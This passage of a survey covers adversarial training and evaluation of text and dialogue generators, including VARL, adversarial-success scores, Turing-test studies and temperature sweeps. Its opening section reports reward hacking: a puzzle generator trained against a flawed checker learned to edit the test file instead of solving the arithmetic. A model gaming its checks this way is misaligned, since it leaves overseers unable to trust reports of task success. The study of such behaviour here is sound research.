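**Solving puzzles with a flawed checker.** The generator had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution and the file that tests it. Because the checker used the returned test file, the generator could pass by editing the test. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and only about 1% of answers involved cheating. When training used the checker alone, the generator stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test file instead.

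A penalty for moving away from the likelihood-trained model did not prevent cheating. At each of the three strengths Damani and colleagues tried, including zero, more than 96% of answers involved cheating. They point out that the penalty compares answers word by word, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the wording of an honest one. The discriminator instead judges both files as a whole. Under VARL, cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell again, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

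The final cheating rate is lower than the theory of the adversarial game predicts. A language model wrote the example solutions, and 10% of them cheated. If only 1% of the generator's passing answers cheated, an ideal discriminator would score cheating at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 0.91, and honest answers at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or 0.48. That should push cheating back up towards 10%. VARL's replay buffer may have kept the score for cheating low, or the generator may have cheated in a visibly different way from the examples. Relying on a discriminator to remove a fault that its own examples contain would be unwise.

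Damani and colleagues also trained generators on the discriminator's score without the check. In bug fixing, this kept the edits small but did not raise accuracy. In the puzzles, there was little cheating and no meaningful gain in accuracy, and in story writing the share of wins rose only marginally. They explain the bug-fixing result by saying that every human example visibly contains a small edit, while correctness is only implicit. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correct programs, its score would have worked as a check and raised accuracy.

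They compared multiplying the two rewards with adding them on two of the tasks. In bug fixing it made little difference, probably because making small edits doesn't conflict with producing a correct program. In the puzzles, adding worked much worse. Suppose early in training an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and scores 0.6 with the discriminator, while cheating always passes the check and scores 0.02. Under addition, an honest attempt averages 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and cheating gets 1 + 0.02 = 1.02, so cheating gets the higher reward despite its low discriminator score. Under multiplication, an honest attempt averages 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and cheating gets 1 × 0.02 = 0.02.

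## Testing whether the replies pass as human

A generator can earn a high reward just by fooling its own discriminator, so adversarial evaluation uses a separate classifier, the evaluator, which shares no parameters with that discriminator. The evaluator learns to distinguish human replies from those of the finished generator. If the evaluator is good, more mistakes on new conversations indicate a better imitation.

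### The first trial, on email replies

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tried the idea on Smart Reply, a feature of Google's Inbox app that suggested short answers to emails. An automatic test was attractive because Google's engineers could not read the emails, which made human ratings difficult. The generator was an encoder-decoder like the one used in the product, and Kannan and Vinyals kept it fixed.

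They took emails that the generator had not trained on and replaced the human reply in half of them with one sampled from the generator. They then trained a recurrent network to distinguish the human replies from the generated ones. It was right 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

To find out what the evaluator had learned, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails, then ranked the replies separately by the evaluator's score and by the generator's own probability. Among replies of equal length, the two rankings were practically unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.02. For "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?", the generator's top one-word replies were "Yes", "No" and "yes", while the evaluator's were "Ya", "Maybe" and "Yeah".

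These preferences pointed to two faults that people had already found in such generators, replies of the wrong length and too many stock phrases. But the evaluator also gave long replies high scores even when they made no sense, and it tended to favour rarer words even when they did not improve the answer, as with "Ya" instead of "Yes".

Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a generator with a better score would do better with human judges. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) makes the same criticism, and *On the Use of Linguistic Features* (2021) adds that such evaluators may overfit.

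### What adversarial success measures

Li and colleagues turned the evaluator's accuracy into a score for their 2017 system:

$$\text{adversarial success} = 1 - \text{the evaluator's accuracy on held-out dialogues}.$$

The score counts the evaluator's mistakes, both machine replies labeled as human and human replies labeled as machine. With equal numbers of human and machine dialogues, a perfect generator scores 0.5, because the evaluator can do no better than chance.

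The best possible evaluator assigns each reply to whichever source uses it more. For a history $x$, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \max\big(p(y \mid x),\, q(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $p$ is the human probability of reply $y$ and $q$ is the generator's. Take the earlier example of a model that has learned human habits perfectly, and a question that people answer with "I don't know" 5% of the time and with a hundred specific answers the rest of the time. If the model draws its replies at random, $q$ equals $p$ and the score is a perfect 0.5. If it searches for the most probable reply, it always says "I don't know". An evaluator that labels this reply "machine" and every other reply "human" is then right about all the machine replies and 95% of the human ones. Its accuracy is 97.5%, and the same model scores 0.025.

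The method used to select words can therefore affect the score more than how well the model was trained. A weak evaluator inflates the score because its mistakes count in the generator's favour, and one that guesses at random gives every generator a score of 0.5.

### Testing the evaluator first

Li and colleagues dealt with weak evaluators by giving them an examination. They set up four scenarios in which they knew how a perfect evaluator would score:

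| Examples labelled "human" | Examples labelled "machine" | Adversarial success with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 0.5 |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | Dialogues made up of random utterances | 0 |
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues in which the next utterance replaces the reply | 0 |

The evaluator reliability error is the average distance between the evaluator's score and the correct score across the four scenarios. The errors quoted earlier, such as 0.193 for the hierarchical network, were measured this way. The most reliable design, with an error of 0.152, combined the network's features with individual words, the probability of the reply given the history, and the probability of the history given the reply. Li and colleagues still used the hierarchical network for their main results because they could train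 it as a single system.

These errors are larger than they look. An evaluator that flips a coin is right in the first two scenarios and off by 0.5 in the other two, so its average error is only 0.25. The hierarchical network was not much better. If it made no error in the first two scenarios, its error in the last two averaged 0.386, so it identified scrambled conversations only about 61% of the time. An evaluator like this can learn the patterns of a particular generator but is poor at detecting replies that do not fit.

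### The results of 2017

That weakness matters most when a system draws its words at random, because the replies are then varied and sometimes incoherent. Li and colleagues added a check for this case, called machine-against-random accuracy. An evaluator must distinguish the generator's replies from human replies picked at random without regard to the conversation. Low accuracy is bad here because it means the generator's replies look as if they came from some other conversation.

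| System | Adversarial success | Machine-against-random accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training, beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Likelihood training, greedy search | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood training, random sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Mutual information, reranking by how well the reply predicts the message | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Mutual information, penalty for replies that are common overall | 0.090 | 0.880 |
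| Adversarial training, REINFORCE | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, REGS | 0.098 | 0.952 |

Random sampling scored by far the highest on adversarial success, although it produced replies such as "objects pick objects up objects". Part of its lead is legitimate, because random draws come closer to the human mix of replies than search does. The rest probably arises because the evaluator fails to detect incoherent replies, which are harder to learn to recognize than stock phrases because they take a different form each time. The accuracy of 0.679 in the last column supports this explanation.

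Even a system that always said "I don't know" would pass this check easily, since random human replies are nothing like that. Consistent with this, beam search scores 0.942. It would also help to know how genuine replies score, because the evaluator's trouble with scrambled conversations suggests they might not do much better than the sampled ones.

The evaluator was right 90.2% of the time about REGS, the best of the adversarially trained systems. If its mistakes fell evenly on both sides, it caught about nine in ten of the system's replies, so few of them passed as human even with a mediocre judge. REGS beat every system that used search, but it led the second mutual-information system by only 0.008, and plain REINFORCE fell behind that system. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test suits their method, because adversarial training optimises something close to adversarial success.

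The comparison by human judges was more favourable. For each of 200 items, three crowd workers decided which of two outputs was better. The baseline was the 2015 mutual-information system.

| Material | Adversarial system better | Tie | Mutual-information system better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Simulated conversations of three turns | 72% | 18% | 10% |

The margin is large, and the 2016 system with hand-written rewards had improved only the longer conversations. But the judges never had to say whether a person had written a reply, so the result shows only that they liked the new system's replies better. They could have strongly preferred those replies and still recognized both systems' replies as machine-written.

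Later studies that re-ran REGS as a baseline got more mixed results. On DailyDialog, its replies were more varied than those from likelihood training, but in Tuan and Lee's tests they were slightly less coherent.

### Human and machine evaluators on the same task

Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, tested whether people could do the evaluator's job by giving the same task to a classifier and 137 crowd workers. The classifier had trained on 3.3 million short passages of dialogue that ended with either the real last utterance (positive examples) or a random replacement (negative examples). The crowd workers read one or two utterances and decided whether the next one was the actual continuation or a random response. Three workers judged each passage.

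In a second experiment, Bruni and Fernández replaced the random utterances with replies from an encoder-decoder trained on film subtitles. The table gives accuracy in both experiments. Guessing would again give 50%.

| Source of the dialogue | Random replies: people | Random replies: classifier | Generated replies: people | Generated replies: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 67.0% | 58.3% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
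| Film scripts | 67.7% | 67.7% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Film subtitles | 64.0% | 73.7% | 51.1% | 70.0% |

People could not tell generated replies from real ones. They accepted 66% to 80% of the generated replies as real, and 68% to 76% of the real ones. With so little context, almost any reply can make sense, and people tend to accept a reply when they are unsure. The judges also often disagreed with each other.

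The classifier did better, although it was not trained on any generated replies. Each source contributed only 60 items, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the 56.7% could be luck. The average of 63% over all three sources is hard to explain as luck. The classifier's verdicts hardly agreed with the human majority's, so it was using other evidence. It tended to accept replies whose internal representation resembled that of the preceding utterances.

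Bruni and Fernández removed repeated replies from the sample because those replies would have made the human task trivial. This was sensible for their purpose, but it also hid repetition, the main symptom of dullness. A test for overused replies has to include them.

### A language model that people take for human

Language models have since become much better at passing as human, without needing adversarial training. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. Some language models were prompted to act as a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang, while others were told only briefly to convince the participant that they were human. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a control to show that participants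 could recognise a poor imitation.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a version with 15-minute conversations. The figures for this longer test come from Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The table shows how often participants picked the machine as the human.

| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
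|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing any of the model's parameters. By the 2017 definition, its adversarial success is 0.73 with people as evaluators, compared with 0.098 for REGS against a classifier. The two tests are very different, but a model given a paragraph of instructions can now pass a human test that was out of reach in 2017. Human results for a generator trained with a discriminator reward mean little until the generator is compared with a well-prompted model.

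As with Turing-RL's 57% in chat, a rate above one half suggests that the participants noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing their verdicts would give the right answer 73% of the time.

### Why a classifier can succeed where people fail

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute tests. Each judge had to decide which transcript in a pair had a human witness, as the interrogators had done live.

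| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| DistilBERT, trained on labelled transcripts | 78.5% | – | – |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89.4% | about the same | about the same |

The persona lowered the accuracy of the interrogators and both prompted judges by 29 to 37 percentage points but had little effect on GPTZero's, probably because the prompt changes the features that people pay attention to. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style. The persona prompt included instructions to keep most replies under five words, omit the full stop at the end of a sentence and not show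 wide knowledge. These instructions remove the polish and encyclopedic answers that people expect from a machine, but leave other statistical patterns that no interrogator would notice, such as a preference for certain words in certain positions.

A classifier can tell generated replies from human ones by small habits because it can add them up. If it guesses correctly from one message 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine independent messages would be right 73% of the time, and over 25 messages 85%. Real messages are not independent, and the gain varies in practice. The discriminators in the DIAL project became more accurate as sessions went on, but Hager and colleagues found no steady improvement with length.

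A classifier trained on many conversations can also detect repetition that isn't visible in a single one. In Hager's collection, the same character, a laconic 19-year-old gamer, appears in 271 of the 557 pairs. An interrogator who meets him in one conversation has no reason for suspicion, but a classifier with access to the labels can learn to recognise him. This may account for part of DistilBERT's result. Its training data also included the interrogators' messages, which could contain other clues.

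Classifiers have weaknesses that people don't share. GPTZero identified the human in only 59.0% of the pairs with ELIZA, because it had learned to recognize text from language models and ELIZA isn't a language model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time on those pairs. DetectGPT, another detector based on word probabilities, scored 46.3% overall, no better than guessing. The best prompted judges were also newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar output in training, so they could do worse against current systems.

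For speech, however, people outperformed prompted AI judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues with 72.8% accuracy, while nine AI models averaged 45.3% and the best reached 62.8%. Several models labeled nearly every dialogue human. Prompted judges therefore need the same testing as trained ones before anyone relies on them.

### A test protocol

The following procedure combines the controls of 2017 with what the later experiments add.

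1. Choose the decoding method that users will get, and apply it to the trained generator and to the likelihood-trained model it started from. Include an ordinary language model with a carefully written persona prompt as a third system.
2. Set aside human conversations that nobody has used to train either network or to pick a checkpoint. Have every system reply to the same histories, and keep repeated replies in the sample.
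3. Train a new evaluator for each system on equal numbers of human and machine replies, and test it on conversations it has not seen. Repeat this from several random starting points, as *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) does with three. Try more than one type of evaluator and give most weight to the most accurate, because a weak one flatters the generator.
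4. Put each evaluator through the four control scenarios and compare its reliability error with the 0.25 of a coin flip. Then run the machine-against-random check on every system and on the genuine human replies.
5. Report accuracy on human and machine replies separately, first for single replies and then for whole conversations. Report each evaluator separately too, because a combined pass rate like UserLM-2.0's can hide how easily some of them recognise the system.
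6. Let people chat with the system and with a person side by side. Transcripts are a poor substitute, since Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that people who only read them were less accurate than live interrogators. Add a weak chatbot such as ELIZA, because a failure to spot the system means little if the participants cannot spot ELIZA either.
7. Fix the number of human judgements in advance. If people really choose the machine 40% of the time, about 200 independent judgements give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from one half. At 45% it takes nearly 800. DIAL's human test had 100 for each simulator.
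8. Ask a different group which replies are better, without mentioning machines. The 2017 system did well on this question while its replies were still easy to recognise.

If people can tell the system's replies from human ones but the evaluator cannot, the evaluator is missing a difference and its score should not count as evidence of success. If only the evaluator can tell them apart, the next step is to find out how, by removing suspected clues such as length or punctuation from both sets of replies and retraining the evaluator. If its accuracy then drops to chance, the generator had a superficial habit that is probably easy to correct, but if accuracy stays high, the difference is in the generator's choice of words or content.

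## Comparing the result with ordinary likelihood training

A discriminator reward takes more computation and effort than likelihood training alone, so it is worth using only if it produces a better generator. Testing both models with the decoding method that users will encounter shows which one to deploy, but not which training method is better, because a decoding setting that suits one model may suit the other badly. For models that sample their words, the main such setting is temperature.

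### How temperature changes a generator

A generator first gives each word $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, then turns the scores into probabilities. Sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities. Suppose that after "The film was" the model scores "good" at 2, "long" at 1 and "purple" at 0, and that these are the only words it knows:

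| Temperature | "good" | "long" | "purple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

If every word in a 20-word reply had the same risk of an odd choice as this one, 85% of replies would contain at least one odd word at $T = 1$, but only 27% at $T = 0.5$. The sensible alternative "long" also becomes half as likely, so the replies grow more alike. Lowering the temperature therefore raises almost any generator's score on a test that measures only quality, without further training.

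*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on the artificial data introduced with SeqGAN, where a lower score means the known source is more likely to produce the output. SeqGAN scored 8.74, and the best of three later adversarial systems scored 6.91. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at temperature $T = 1$, 5.50 at $T = 0.4$ and 4.58 at $T = 0.001$. Its best score came at the lowest temperature, where it produces the same sequence again and again.

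### Drawing a quality-against-variety curve

Measuring variety as well as quality helps, but one model often wins on quality and the other on variety. Caccia and colleagues resolved such cases with a temperature sweep:

1. Choose a measure of quality and a measure of variety.
2. Generate equally large samples from each model at several temperatures.
3. Plot each sample as a point, with quality on one axis and variety on the other, and join the points that belong to the same model.
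4. Compare the models' quality at equal variety.

If one model's curve is better throughout, that model is the better choice whatever balance the user wants, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on the balance. If the adversarially trained model's points fall on the likelihood-trained model's curve, lowering the likelihood-trained model's temperature would work just as well as adversarial training.

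BLEU and self-BLEU are commonly used together. BLEU-5 measures how many of the sequences of up to five words in a generated text also occur in real text. Self-BLEU compares the text with other generated texts in the same way, so a high value means the generator's outputs are repetitive. The table gives some of the scores that Caccia and colleagues collected for news sentences and image captions. LeakGAN is an adversarial system that also gives the generator the discriminator's internal features.

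| Text | News: BLEU-5 | News: self-BLEU-5 | Captions: BLEU-5 | Captions: self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training ($T = 0.8$ for news) | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

On captions, LeakGAN and the likelihood-trained model have equal BLEU, but the likelihood-trained model's sentences are more varied. On news, the likelihood-trained model beats LeakGAN on both BLEU and variety. SeqGAN's news sentences are more varied than the likelihood-trained model's but much worse, so a single point for each model doesn't show which is better. Only the full curve of quality against variety shows that the likelihood-trained model is ahead.

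BLEU is a poor measure of quality, however. The likelihood-trained model scores higher than real news, and when Caccia and colleagues raised its temperature until its BLEU matched that of real text, its sentences often made little sense. They therefore repeated the comparison with two language-model scores. To measure quality, they used a model trained on real text to score how predictable the generated text was. To measure variety, they trained a model on the generated text and tested how well it predicted real text, since its predictions are poor if the generator leaves out much of what people write. MAUVE combines both kinds of error in a single score.

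### Three comparisons from 2018

To test adversarial training fairly, Caccia and colleagues built their own system from SeqGAN and later improvements, including rewards for each step and alternating likelihood updates. They tried 300 configurations on each dataset, six times as many as for likelihood training. Their system beat the official versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN on the artificial data, but the likelihood-trained model did better than all three at every balance of quality and variety, on both artificial data and news. Only cooperative training, a related method without reinforcement learning, matched the likelihood-trained model on the artificial data, and it did worse on real text.

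The best adversarial configurations used long pretraining and the smallest learning rates, so they stayed closest to the likelihood-trained model. The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias, the problem these systems were meant to fix, did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training.

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, focused on the effects of tuning and random variation between training runs. They trained each kind of model on 600,000 short English sentences, tried up to 100 settings, and retrained with the best one seven times. Human raters scored how grammatical and understandable the sentences were, from 1 to 5. Lower is better in the other columns.

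| Training | Distance between sentence vectors | Quality by language model | Variety by language model | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.273 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.316 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| Reward per word, partial sentences | 0.364 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
| Reward per word, rollouts | 0.348 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 |

Semeniuta and colleagues found no adversarial system convincingly better than likelihood training. They also did not find likelihood training convincingly better than the adversarial version with one reward per sentence, which scored higher on quality and lower on variety. Lowering the likelihood-trained model's temperature would have the same effect, so without a temperature sweep we cannot tell from the table whether adversarial training did anything more. The difference in human ratings between the two is smaller than the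 variation between runs of the one-reward version. When the researchers chose settings by the distance between sentence vectors, the lowest learning rate for the generator tended to do best, which means hardly training it adversarially.

The human ratings also showed that BLEU can be badly misleading. One system that passed the gradient through continuous outputs had a BLEU score of 0.197, close to the likelihood-trained model's 0.204, but it wrote sentences such as "a little girl is wearing dogss", and raters gave it only 1.4.

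Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, asked how well adversarial generators predict real text. Some of these generators output only characters or words, without probabilities. The remedy is to give the generator the beginning of a real text, sample its next character 2,000 times and use the frequencies as estimated probabilities. The score is the average number of bits needed per character,

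$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th character of the real text and $q$ is the generator's probability. On Wikipedia text, SeqGAN needed 1.85 bits after likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training. Its uncertainty thus grew from the equivalent of 3.6 equally likely characters to 4.0. The best language models of the time needed 1.19, but they also had better architectures, so the change within SeqGAN is the fairer comparison.

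This test favours likelihood training, which optimises the same quantity. It also always gives the model real text to continue, so it does not measure exposure bias, as Tevet and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that adversarial training made SeqGAN a worse model of the full range of human text, but not that its output was worse to read. Tevet and colleagues also looked at samples and noticed a slight decline in quality.

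Later sweeps mostly gave the same result. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) found that likelihood training did best on measures that combine quality and diversity. ScratchGAN scored slightly better than likelihood training on the distance between sentence vectors, but the language-model scores of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues suggested that its output was less varied.

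### Does the result hold for dialogue?

The generators in the 2018 comparisons were mostly small recurrent networks trained from scratch, and they generated text without a prompt. A dialogue model responds to a conversation history, which may help the discriminator because it can also check whether the reply fits that history.

A prompt also makes variety harder to measure. At a temperature near zero, an unprompted generator produces the same text repeatedly, whereas a dialogue model can still produce a different reply to each history. Variety across histories and variety among replies to the same history therefore need separate curves.

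Lowering the temperature also trades diversity for quality in dialogue. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) scored a dialogue model separately for quality, using human judgements, and for diversity, with 1 the best possible score on each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised quality from 0.56 to 0.92 but cut diversity from 1.0 to 0.57. A human rating at a single temperature can therefore mislead here too.

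In 2017, Li and colleagues tested their likelihood-trained model only with search and with ordinary random sampling, the two ends of such a curve. On adversarial success, search scored below REGS and random sampling scored above it, but many of the sampled replies did not fit the conversation. An intermediate temperature might have matched REGS's score with replies that still fit, so these results do not show that adversarial training works better than lowering the temperature.

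Two studies give partial comparisons for conversations of several turns. *Multi-turn Dialogue Response Generation in an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2018) added a discriminator to HRED, a recurrent dialogue model that reads several earlier turns, to make hredGAN. *DLGNet* (Olabiyi and Mueller, 2019) then compared HRED and several adversarial systems with likelihood-trained transformers, which use the same architecture as today's language models. The test data were film dialogues and technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. BLEU measures how much a generated reply overlaps with the human reply.

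| System | Training | Film: BLEU-2 | Film: distinct-2 | Ubuntu: BLEU-2 | Ubuntu: distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRED | Likelihood | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| hredGAN, better version | Adversarial | 0.061 | 0.172 | 0.022 | 0.182 |
| aBoots, a later recurrent system | Adversarial | 0.094 | 0.348 | 0.023 | 0.519 |
| DLGNet, 117 million parameters, no pretraining | Likelihood | 0.180 | 0.458 | 0.022 | 0.407 |
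| DLGNet, 345 million parameters, pretrained | Likelihood | 0.274 | 0.474 | 0.031 | 0.563 |

Among similar recurrent networks, those trained adversarially had far more variety and slightly more overlap. But HRED always chose its most probable word, so its score is weak evidence of the variety it could have reached at a higher temperature. The larger transformer, trained without a discriminator, then beat the adversarial systems. The table cannot show whether a discriminator would also have improved the transformer, because Olabiyi and Mueller changed the architecture, tokenization and training examples at the same time.

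*Boosting Naturalness of Language in Task-oriented Dialogues via Adversarial Training* (2020) provides a more direct test. It trained a model to turn structured facts into sentences. Three raters scored 100 examples for accuracy and naturalness, and the version without adversarial training came last of four systems. But the model is given the content to express, so the result is only weak evidence about choosing what to say in open conversation.

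### Replies in defence of adversarial training

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) argued in *ColdGANs* that earlier systems had trained their discriminators on the wrong samples. They trained one discriminator on summaries sampled at $T = 1$ and another on summaries from greedy search, then tested each on both kinds. The table shows the average estimated probability that a person wrote the summary.

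| Discriminator's training samples | Human summaries | Greedy summaries | Summaries sampled at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Sampling at $T = 1$ | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

The discriminator trained on random samples could hardly tell greedy summaries from human ones. The reward is therefore least reliable on the kind of text users often see, which comes from greedy or beam search. This result also supports pretraining the discriminator on a mix of replies from search and sampling, as Li and colleagues did.

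Sampling at a lower temperature during training is not enough, because the generator can rescale its word scores to compensate. Caccia and colleagues had already seen the reverse, when systems trained at higher temperatures became less varied in use. Scialom and colleagues therefore sampled at a low temperature but multiplied each update by

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat\pi(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the generator's ordinary probability of the text $y$ and $\hat\pi(y)$ is its probability under the colder sampling. If cold sampling draws a text three times as often as ordinary sampling would, each draw counts for a third. The average gradient stays the same, but training sees more plausible texts, and the discriminator trains on the same cold samples.

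On news sentences, their generator beat likelihood training along the whole curve. On writing questions about a passage, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters scored 19.65 on BLEU-4 with likelihood training, 18.84 with ordinary adversarial training and 20.55 with the best cold-sampling setup. With a larger pretrained model, the gain over likelihood training shrank to 0.37 points. Three human judges rated the larger model's questions 4.36 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.80 after likelihood training, but slightly lower for whether they could be answered. Questions written by people scored only 3.66 for fluency, so a higher fluency score does not mean that a model's questions are more like those people write.

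*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) blamed weak discriminators instead. Wu, Li and Yu used pretrained language models of about 120 million parameters for both the generator and the discriminator, and the discriminator compared each generated text with the human text for the same prompt. They also limited the size of each generator update and mixed in human texts with a fixed reward, much as the 2017 system did. Adding pretrained models alone to earlier adversarial methods had not worked.

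Crowd workers compared the result with a likelihood-trained version of the same generator, making 500 judgements per task:

| Task | Adversarial better | Likelihood better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentence from given words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Ending for a given story | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

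Only the two prompted tasks showed a significant difference. The human comparison used a single sampling setting, but Wu and colleagues also ran a temperature sweep, and their system scored better on automatic measures in both prompted tasks. These results are a good reason not to extend the 2018 verdict to every text generator. Dialogue is more like the prompted tasks than like writing news without a prompt, although a story ending usually has to satisfy more constraints than a casual reply.

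### Large likelihood-trained chatbots

By then, researchers had found a simpler approach to open-domain dialogue. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's Meena, a likelihood-trained model with 2.6 billion parameters. Its training data was 867 million examples of social media conversation, each pairing a response with up to seven earlier turns.

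Crowd workers chatted with each version of Meena and marked whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. In a test with fixed prompts, a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for making sense but 0% for being specific, so its SSA was 35%. The measure therefore penalises the dull replies that discriminator rewards were meant to prevent.

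Across versions of Meena, SSA rose as perplexity fell, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. The best version reached 72%, and better decoding and a filter against repetition raised this to 79%. People scored 86%, and the other chatbots tested scored between 31% and 56%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that reducing perplexity further could bring a chatbot to the human level of SSA.

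Developers had a practical reason to focus on larger likelihood-trained models. Perplexity is easy to measure, and likelihood training reduces it directly. Adversarial training needs a second network and fresh samples from the generator, and Adiwardana and colleagues described it as more complex and less scalable.

Meena's size alone did not prevent dull replies. When asked "Why do you like the ocean?", Meena with beam search returned several variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Its developers instead sampled 20 replies at $T = 0.88$ and kept the most probable one, which gave richer answers. Choosing among 20 samples rather than taking the first raised SSA by about ten percentage points. Both the training objective and the search cause dull replies, and Meena changed only the search.

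Adiwardana and colleagues found the link between perplexity and SSA among versions of one model trained with one objective. They trained no adversarial version, so their result does not show that perplexity could rank a likelihood-trained model against an adversarial one. They also did not measure variety, arguing that the reply a user receives matters most. A chatbot can satisfy that user and still be a poor model of how often people give each possible reply.

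### What has changed since

Most discriminator-based systems from 2025 and 2026 start under better conditions than those from 2018. Their generators are pretrained language models with billions of parameters, so ordinary samples already include good replies for policy gradient to reinforce. Many of their discriminators are pretrained too. These systems often compare several replies to the same prompt, and they limit how far the generator moves, either with a penalty or by training in short rounds. *TextGAIL* had several of these features in 2020, on a much smaller scale.

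Pretraining also makes the likelihood-trained competitor stronger. UserLM-2.0, for example, was easier for a fresh discriminator to recognise than the model it started from.

The discriminator's purpose has often changed as well. VARL and UserLM-2.0 use a discriminator to keep text natural while training the model with other rewards for correct answers or a completed task. Likelihood training alone cannot optimise those rewards, so the more relevant comparison is with a model trained on the same rewards but with a different safeguard in place of the discriminator, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

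When the aim is to match human variety, as in DIAL, a temperature sweep is still an easy control to run. Raising the temperature would probably make the likelihood-trained simulator more varied too. If annotators then identified its output as simulated much more easily than DIAL's, the discriminator would have contributed something that temperature cannot.
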